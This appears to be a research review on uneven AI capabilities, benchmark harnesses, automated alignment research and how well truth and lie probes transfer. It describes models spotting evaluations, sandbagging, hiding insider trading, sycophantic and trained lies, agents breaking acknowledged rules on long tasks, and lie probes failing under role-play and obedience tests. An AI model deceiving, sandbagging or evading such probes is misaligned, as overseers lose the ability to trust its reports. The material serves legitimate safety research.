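Li and colleagues report that the median model had a 27 per cent lead over the best human group on social awareness and a 9 per cent lead on situational awareness. They also state that the median model beat people on only one of the thirteen functions they compared, which was recognising whether a text comes from an evaluation, from training or from ordinary use. That is hard to reconcile with so large a lead on social awareness, so the reported human advantages are more reliable than the models'. The models' skill at recognising evaluations is worrying because a model that behaved well only when tested would need it.

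*AwarenessBench* also compares how much models and people differ from one another on the same function, but its data give no reason to think that people are more alike than models are. On a typical function, 45 points separated the best model from the worst, and 9 points separated the best human group from the worst. These figures do not show how uneven any one test-taker is. They also compare 18 individual models with three averages of twelve people each. Averages vary less than individuals, and three numbers usually span a smaller range than eighteen. If people varied exactly as much as models, their scores followed a bell curve and the three groups did not really differ, the models' range would still be about seven times as large as the human groups' range, whereas the actual ratio is below five.

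### Models mostly differ from people in the same way

There is also evidence that seems to point the other way. If models were very uneven, one might expect a model that is good at coding to be no better than others at mathematics. In fact, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest. Epoch AI measured this by ranking models on each benchmark and comparing the rankings in pairs. If n models appear on both benchmarks and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

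ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. With five models, a correlation of 0.7 could mean that the bottom two keep their places while the best model on one benchmark comes third on the other and the two behind it each move up. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed nearly as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

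Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. That sum accounted for about half of all the variation. The benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive and fairly similar weights. The remaining variation was mostly indistinguishable from noise, apart from a weak second component. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on this component because they were good at agentic tasks and comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics.

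Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger pattern. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single component explained 90 per cent of the variance, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent psychologists typically find in people. Taken at face value, this means models' abilities rise and fall together more than people's do.

Release dates explain part of this. If every pupil in a school, from age five to eighteen, took tests of reading, arithmetic and long jump, one component, basically age, would dominate the results, even if the pupils in each class had very different talents. Krakauer's sample runs from Llama 2 in 2023 to the reasoning models of late 2024 and after, and later models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. Its data on METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete,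 run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Comparing only models of about the same age can reduce the problem. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks and found that the leading component's share fell from 92 per cent in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent in the latest period. The drop is not yet evidence that models are becoming more specialised, because the latest period contains only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would give the leading component a share of about 60 per cent. Krakauer himself says the sample is too small to confirm specialisation.

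Even if the correlations were undisputed, they would be compatible with very uneven abilities. They describe how models differ from each other, whereas the jaggedness index measures unevenness by how models differ from people. Here are three invented models, scored in human standard deviations from the average adult.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Coding | 0 | +1 | +2 |
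| Long-term memory | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| Standard deviation of the three scores | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 |

If each of three successive models beats the last by the same amount at every skill, every correlation between the skills is 1, and a single component explains all the variation. All three models could still be five standard deviations better at recall than at memory, compared with people. Adding the same number to every model's score on one benchmark never changes a correlation, so we can't use correlations among models to measure how far the whole group is from the human average on each test; that requires human scores.

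Real systems seem to follow this pattern. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities and found that performance varied more between capabilities than between model families. They had a language model rate the demands of each benchmark question from 0 to 5, then estimated the level at which each system began to fail. They intended level 1 to be something most adults could manage and level 5 something only a small minority could. But they set those levels by judgement and have not yet profiled people in the same way, so the result is better evidence that the systems resemble one another than of exactly how they compare with people.

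The resemblance between models matters for the bootstrapping argument, which relies on AI systems to help with oversight. When a developer asks one model to check another, the two will often have the same weak spots.

### Puzzle games

People's clearest lead over AI was on abstract puzzles, but on one such test, ARC-AGI-3, that lead went from almost total to small or non-existent in under six months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation had solved all 135 games when it came out in March 2026, and the best model scored 0.37 per cent.

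Those two facts are not on the same scale. For each level a model completes, it scores

min(1, (h/a)²),

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1 per cent for the level, and later levels count for more. One that finished every level but took 26 per cent more actions than the person would score 63 per cent. An average player would also score below 100, because the standard is the second-best of ten. The scores from March still show that models were doing very badly, but they exaggerate the distance from an ordinary person.

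Scores also depend on the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and determines what information the model can keep between moves.

| Model | ARC Prize's standard test | With the model's reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test, July 2026) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | |
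| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Early models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Later models scored higher. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a new high of 30.2 per cent on 24 July. It also reports 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the older puzzle sets that help to define the four-axis model's puzzle scale.

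GPT-5.6 Sol shows how strange an AI system's mix of abilities can look. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says the model's low score was puzzling because the same model had, by OpenAI's account, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the system summarise older material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent with these changes, nearly a fivefold increase, although OpenAI's title claims only a tripling. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that settings available to every customer are fair but harnesses custom-made for the benchmark are not.

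ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent for the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent for the Provider Adapter, and adds that Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The four-axis researchers' estimate that models will reach expert level at puzzles in spring 2027 does not account for these results, which came out just after they were writing in the last days of August.

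Astra's near-perfect score owes a lot to the harness, the software around the model, as Constantin (2026) emphasises in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. But the model had improved too, so the title goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol had also been able to keep its reasoning in OpenAI's test and scored 38.3 per cent, and Astra's score in the Standard harness was eight times Sol's official score.

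Because the harness has such a large effect, it is harder to identify a model's weakest skill. A harness that preserves a model's reasoning makes up for a little of its missing long-term memory, at least for the length of a game, and a developer can change the harness in days without training a new model. Tests of the model alone may therefore underestimate the system people use. Anyone relying on poor memory to keep a system manageable would have to test its memory again after every change to the harness.

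A high score on one test can also make a weakness seem more fully fixed than it is. The Decoder reports that in a trial with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and zero on an unfamiliar one. Opus 5 has a milder version of the problem. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with Opus 5 having trained on puzzles of the same genre. Anthropic could have done this because ARC-AGI-3's format was already public, though the Witness results cannot show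 what data the company used.

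## Will the first transformative systems be uneven too?

If Anthropic did train Opus 5 on puzzles of that genre, it would have made the model uneven in an ordinary way, since models improve most at what developers train them to do. Much of that training is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a checker rewards the successful attempts, and training makes such attempts more likely. This takes an enormous number of rewards, so it works best where a computer can assign them, for instance by running code against tests or comparing a sum with the known answer. Toner contrasts such tasks with business strategy, which may take years to prove right or wrong, and with planning children's summer camps, which isn't intellectually demanding but is hard to score.

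Another cause is uneven training data. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a vast body of text, which covers some fields far better than others. People can make up for gaps in what they have learned by applying knowledge from other fields, but models seem to do this less well. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". It also describes an Apple study of simple arithmetic problems. One problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five were smaller than average, which doesn't affect the total. Every model in the study did substantially worse when problems included such irrelevant remarks. The study dates from 2025, so it is better evidence of how models can fail than of how often they fail this way now.

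Models also lack lasting memory. Toner describes a colleague who manages the finances of a research centre at Georgetown University. The job involves several awkward web portals, partly outdated guidance, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. A person learns this over months. A model has only its training and whatever fits in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Most of this knowledge isn't written down, whereas a code base is already text. Toner expects further gaps where opponents try to trick a system, and in work that depends on physical experience, such as the advice of a laboratory scientist who has tinkered for forty years.

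Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, put the effect of training into a formula. They treat a model's level on skill i as a function Cᵢ of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step moves the parameters a small distance η against g, the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). To a first approximation, the skill changes by

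ΔCᵢ ≈ −η ⟨∇Cᵢ, g⟩,

where the brackets measure how far the direction that improves the skill overlaps with the gradient. A skill therefore improves quickly if the changes that reduce the loss also happen to improve the skill. Suppose most of the loss rewards short-range prediction and a small part, with weight ε, rewards long-range behaviour. If the main part contributes at most δ to a long-range skill and the small part would contribute at most M at full weight, the skill gains at most η(δ + εM) per step. With δ = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and M = 1, that is 0.06η, while a skill that gains 1η from the main part improves about seventeen times as fast.

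Shu and Wei offer theory rather than experiments, and their main theorem, that uneven training effort produces uneven gains, doesn't follow from their assumptions, because the same effort can improve a skill more at one stage of training than at another. Suppose a unit of effort adds one unit of skill early in training and two units later. A skill that receives 1 unit of effort early and 0.25 late gains 1.5, and so does a skill that receives none early and 0.75 late, even though the total effort was 1.25 units for the first and 0.75 for the second. It is still true that a skill that does little to reduce the training loss will improve slowly unless it benefits from training on something else.

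### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI gives two explanations of why benchmark scores rise and fall together, which differ in how often training one skill improves others. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve the model by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for work on each. AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else, whereas early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialised programs at a range of language tasks.

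Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. A skill that no developer had trained for would reveal the difference, since it should improve with the rest in the deep world and stay behind in the contingent one. Epoch AI suggests checking whether models' scores on unusual tasks follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what models have seen in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. The sample of tests is also biased, because tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention.

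Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. It sees weak evidence for it in Claude models, which were strong at agentic tasks but not equally strong in advanced mathematics. It sees somewhat stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries, though developers might also buy it if the deep explanation were true and training on that material improved everything else.

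Systems would stay uneven by default in both worlds. In the deep world, all skills improve together, so the existing gaps remain. In the contingent world, a system's strengths and weaknesses depend on what developers pay to improve. They could fix any weakness they know how to train away, but would have little reason to fix those that customers don't mind.

### Closing the gaps

Individual weaknesses have often disappeared quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years now last only months, and this also happened with ARC-AGI-3. The fall in the jaggedness index between two Gemini models is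 weaker evidence of the same trend.

A more ambitious argument is that a system good enough at AI research could find its own weaknesses and train them away. Toner calls this a canonical case for expecting unevenness to end, though she is not persuaded that it will. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a limited version of the idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The work came largely from Anthropic, which develops Claude, so the results are partly the developer's own report. The researchers built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and tried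 again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

c = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

so raising a score from 60 to 80 per cent gives c = 0.5. The agents then had to maximise the geometric mean of c across several benchmarks. A method with c = 0.64 on one benchmark and 0.04 on another gets 0.16 instead of the ordinary average of 0.34, which discourages agents from neglecting the harder one.

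For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers had up to eight hours and submitted each idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

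In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is the closest thing so far to one system helping to align its successor, but the experiment covered only the ten known problems.

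All these repairs depended on being able to measure the problem. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, and that failures which appear only over days of work will take much longer to fix. An automated researcher of this kind would therefore remove the weaknesses that are easiest to score, which are also the ones ordinary reinforcement learning removes best.

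### Longer tasks reveal other weaknesses

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied work that is much harder to score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model receives data that differ from the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power for experiments.

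The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers had to patch one software bug. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses were sensible and resembled the authors' own early ideas, but they gave up on them too easily. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never changed course, though it had about 110 hours left. It argued instead that no such detector could exist, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Over time, they also broke rules they had acknowledged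 at the start.

An hour-long task would hardly reveal that an agent forgets its instructions after three days or cannot pace itself over six, so longer tasks can expose new weaknesses even as models master the shorter ones. A bug in the agents' software complicates this. It crashed their sessions fourteen times in one run and five in the other, and the agents lost some of what they had accumulated. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, because both papers had much the same faults.

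They also gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. It made similar mistakes, except that it overspent, using up its $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The results are weak evidence of how often agents fail at research in general, but every run combined good engineering with poor judgement.

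That contrast may not last. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. If such reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as rewards and train for judgement directly. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

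### What the companies report

The companies' self-reported figures also show agents doing much of the work while people direct it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People had to step in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, but this is weak evidence that they are bad at it, because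 deciding what to study takes far fewer words than writing the code.

Anthropic rates AI's role in its work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none at AL5. The company based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that it also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which might allow an independent check. The 26 per cent figure measures a share of the work rather than a level of skill, so it could rise a long way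 through engineering alone.

Anthropic also reports progress in judgement. According to gentic.news, Anthropic found that its best model's choice of next step in research sessions was better than the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But a model that is good at choosing next steps can still fail to notice that the whole project should stop, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did.

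### What profile does a transformative system need?

A system that lacks judgement could still transform the world if people supplied the judgement. How much this would slow things down depends on how much of the work people have to do. If AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it s times as fast, while people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s].

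This is Amdahl's law. With f = 0.9 and s = 20, the factor is about 6.9, and it can never exceed 10 however fast the AI becomes. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company describes one possible future in which firms of 100 people do the work of 10,000 while people keep control of the direction. For that hundredfold increase, people could do no more than 1 per cent of the original work. Choosing research directions might take about that much, but checking every line of code would take far more.

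So a weakness has to disappear only if people would need a lot of time to make up for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes the related criticism that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating all of it.

The necessary skills also depend on what AI transforms first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) sketches three possible paths. The first two columns below summarise them, and the other two are inferences about the ability profile each path would involve.

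| Path | What happens first | Skills required | Skills that could lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement | Coding, experiments, research judgement | Physical work, most professions |
| Turbocharged economy | AI takes on larger tasks in many industries, while research still needs people | Reliable work on long tasks in many fields | Research judgement |
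| Epistemics first | AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | Broad knowledge, forecasting, clear explanation | Independent work on long projects |

The turbocharged economy comes closest to what the bootstrapping argument assumes, because people would learn by trial and error to manage "human-level-ish" agents before an intelligence explosion began. On the silent path they would get little practice. If epistemic changes came first, the checkers would depend on AI to learn what is true, which could make them much better at their job or mislead them all in the same way. Forethought gives no probabilities, but it is unconvinced by the case for concentrating on the silent path, partly because technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems short of general human ability should already cause a good deal of change.

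On any of these paths, the first transformative systems would probably know more than any single person and write code faster, because current systems already do both and no path requires losing those strengths. Their weaknesses would lie mostly in work that is hard to score or that people could take over cheaply. They would be "roughly human-level" only in the sense that their strengths and weaknesses might average out to near human level.

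This is a problem for premise 5 of the bootstrapping argument, that early systems will be good enough at research to develop better methods before much stronger ones arrive. Research that makes AI more capable has plenty of benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of the hard-to-supervise work that their experiment left out. They worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. An agent could raise a truth probe's score on labelled statements without making it track truth, because a probe that tracked what people would say could earn the same score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even without sabotage, automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be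 wrongly confident that they had aligned the next system. The first system to transform the world by speeding up AI development might therefore be poor at the research needed to make its successors safe.

Developers can influence which skills come first. Toner argues that if progress stays uneven, people should push hard on automating safety research now, so that it becomes one of AI's strengths. So far, safety research gets a small share of the resources. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12 per cent. The company calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally.

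## Does a truth probe that works on one kind of question work on another?

An uneven AI system will be easy for people to check in some fields and hard to check in others. Its developer would have to train a truth probe where correct labels are easy to get, such as in geography or school science, and then rely on it in virology or computer security. This works only if the probe transfers, meaning that it still separates true statements from false ones on material unlike its training data.

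Most researchers measure transfer by AUROC. For a truth probe, this is the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, with ties counting as half. For a lie probe, the comparison is between lies and honest answers. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. An AUROC near zero means the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, so its scores are strongly but inversely related to truth.

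### Early success

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained truth probes on two LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained only on statements comparing the size of two numbers could classify statements about Spanish-English translations as true or false with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Probes transferred better in larger models and when the training data included statements along with their opposites. To check whether the probes were detecting plausible text instead of truth, Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on how probable a text was. These probability probes did worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements were less probable than false ones.

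*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a lie probe in 2025. They gave a model each factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They cut off the end of each statement, leaving "The blue whale is the", for example, without the word that would make it true or false. The probe could therefore learn only how the instruction changed the model's internal state. It still scored above 0.96 on tests in which a model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation, although it also flagged some honest answers.

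Probes can get high scores like these by detecting differences in the prompts rather than lies. In *Rift* (2026), a probe on a model with 1.5 billion parameters transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, with 12 facts in each. But every lie followed a prompt that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so a probe that detected only the game would also have scored 1.0.

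### Changing the topic or changing the kind of lie

Later tests suggest that probes work much better on a new topic than on a new kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 variants of the Goldowsky-Dill probe on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' scores, and the choice of training facts only 2.5 per cent. But these probes are trained without the end of each fact, so the choice of facts should not matter much, and its small effect is weaker evidence about truth probes.

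*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. There were 4,000 examples for ethics and about 1,200 for each of the others. A probe trained on any one type scored above 0.95 on new examples of that type and transferred well to the other four. However, these probes scored only about 0.55 on two sets of lies.

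One of the two sets contained sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted the new answer as a lie if the model had switched from its original answer to the user's. Probes trained on plain facts missed most of these lies. This is worrying because one of the main purposes of a truth probe is to catch a system that tells its checkers what they already believe.

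In the other set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues labelled true statements in this set as lies because they went against what the user had asked for, so a perfect truth probe would score 0 on it. A single probe trained on all the sets did well on each one, and Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists. But that probe had to learn reversed labels for one of the sets, so it cannot be tracking truth alone.

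They also found a way to predict transfer. Suppose probe a comes from one field and probe b from another, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in b's field, which records how each pair of activations varies together. The similarity of the two probes is

aᵀΣb / [√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb)].

This accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer scores, against 56 per cent for the ordinary angle between a and b. The product aᵀΣb is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test examples, so the whole expression is the correlation between those scores. This makes the result less surprising, because a probe whose scores closely match those of a good probe will also be good. Calculating the similarity also requires training b on labels from the new field, which a developer would lack.

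Updating a model can also change how well a probe transfers. A probe trained on four of the five types (all but ethics) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the version of Llama-70B trained only to predict text. The same kind of probe scored 0.62 in the chat version, which was trained further to behave as an assistant.

### Liars' Bench

The most systematic collection of lies is Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), which *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers generated by four open models, in seven datasets. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. The benchmark sets each probe's threshold so that the probe flags 1 per cent of answers to ordinary requests. At that threshold, probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions performed close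 to chance on most of the datasets.

The hardest dataset uses questions from WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge, and the model claims not to know answers that it has been shown to know. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.12, which means it usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Moving the probe to the model's middle layer corrected the ranking, but the probe still detected none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

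Even the better ranking may be misleading, because 125 of the 139 lies on Llama were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore picked out 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." They also built a probe direction without using any lies. They followed 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could with the same scripted denial, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. This direction separated the lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

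Natarajan and colleagues' results on ten datasets, some of them from Liars' Bench, were just as uneven. The standard instructions gave an average of 0.689, ranging from 0.984 on a game in which the model tries to convince someone of a lie to 0.374 on a set in which it contradicts known facts under pressure. The best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, raised the average to 0.721. Using the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but they chose each probe by its score on that same dataset, so some of the gain is luck. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the information, but it was hard to find without examples of the lies to be detected.

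### The truth and the expected answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that scores far below 0.5 can have a simpler cause than the model hiding the truth or no longer representing it. In the paper's game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth if an ally asks for the bit and give the opposite answer if a rival asks. The four possible cases are shown below, with invented scores from a probe trained only on the ally rows.

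| Who asks | Secret bit (the truth) | Expected answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

Suppose one researcher wants a probe for the truth and another wants a probe for the expected answer. On the ally rows, both train on the same activations with the same labels, 1 and 0, so their probes have identical weights. No one can tell from the training data whether such a probe measures the truth or the expected answer.

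The rival rows do distinguish them. As a truth probe, it should score the third row above the fourth, but 0.2 is below 0.8, so its AUROC is 0. As a probe for the expected answer, it should score the fourth row above the third, so its AUROC is 1. The two always add up to one. Let s₁ be the score of a random rival case whose bit is 1, and s₀ the score of one whose bit is 0. The AUROC for truth is

A = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀).

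On rival cases the expected answer is always the opposite of the bit, so using it as the label swaps the two groups:

A′ = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₀ = s₁) = 1 − A.

An AUROC of 0.1 for truth is therefore the same finding as an AUROC of 0.9 for the expected answer. It does not show that the activations no longer encode the truth.

ARC's direct translator and human simulator are indistinguishable in training for the same reason, and more data of the same kind cannot help tell them apart either.

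Training on rival rows with truth labels does help, because no weighted sum of the expected answer and the asker's role can reproduce the truth labels in all four rows. If an ally is coded as 0 and a rival as 1, the sum is u × (expected answer) + v × (role) + c. To match the labels, it must be higher in the first and third rows, where it equals u + c and v + c, than in the second and fourth, where it equals c and u + v + c. That is impossible because both pairs add up to u + v + 2c. A linear probe that gets all four rows right must therefore be using something else in the activations.

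Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on ally cases averaged 0.006 for truth on rival cases over three training runs, while one trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples. The bit also appeared in the prompt, so that probe may have been reading a copy of the input. When Llama-3.1-8B had to infer the bit instead, the best scores for two probes trained on both kinds of case were 0.87 and 0.96. No model that had to infer the bit lied reliably.

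Training on ally cases doesn't always produce a reversed probe. Probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on two models that had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. In another experiment, Jayabahu tested two probes on a Llama model under the same instructions. Both classified every held-out ally case correctly, but one scored 0.080 on the rival cases and the other 0.986. A developer who could only check the ally cases would have had no reason to prefer one over the other.

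### Probes that track obedience

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found the same confusion in probes from earlier research. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers, half in character and half as an ordinary assistant. In the first test, each answer kept its original prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the role-play prompt. In the second, both the true and the false answer followed the role-play prompt.

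A third test pitted truth against obedience. For example, one prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the test compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is incorrect but in the right format. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same role-play prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
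| True and false statements in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat, nearly 130,000 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own mix | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The DolusChat probe had by far the most training data but the worst score in the last column. Von Klinski and colleagues used only simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols for training. They added questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, with both the false answer that followed the instruction and the true answer that didn't. This separates truth from obedience, much as Jayabahu's rival rows do.

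Their perfect score against obedience is unsurprising, since they trained for it. The 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. They expect other confusions to remain, and one result supports this. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the role-play prompt.

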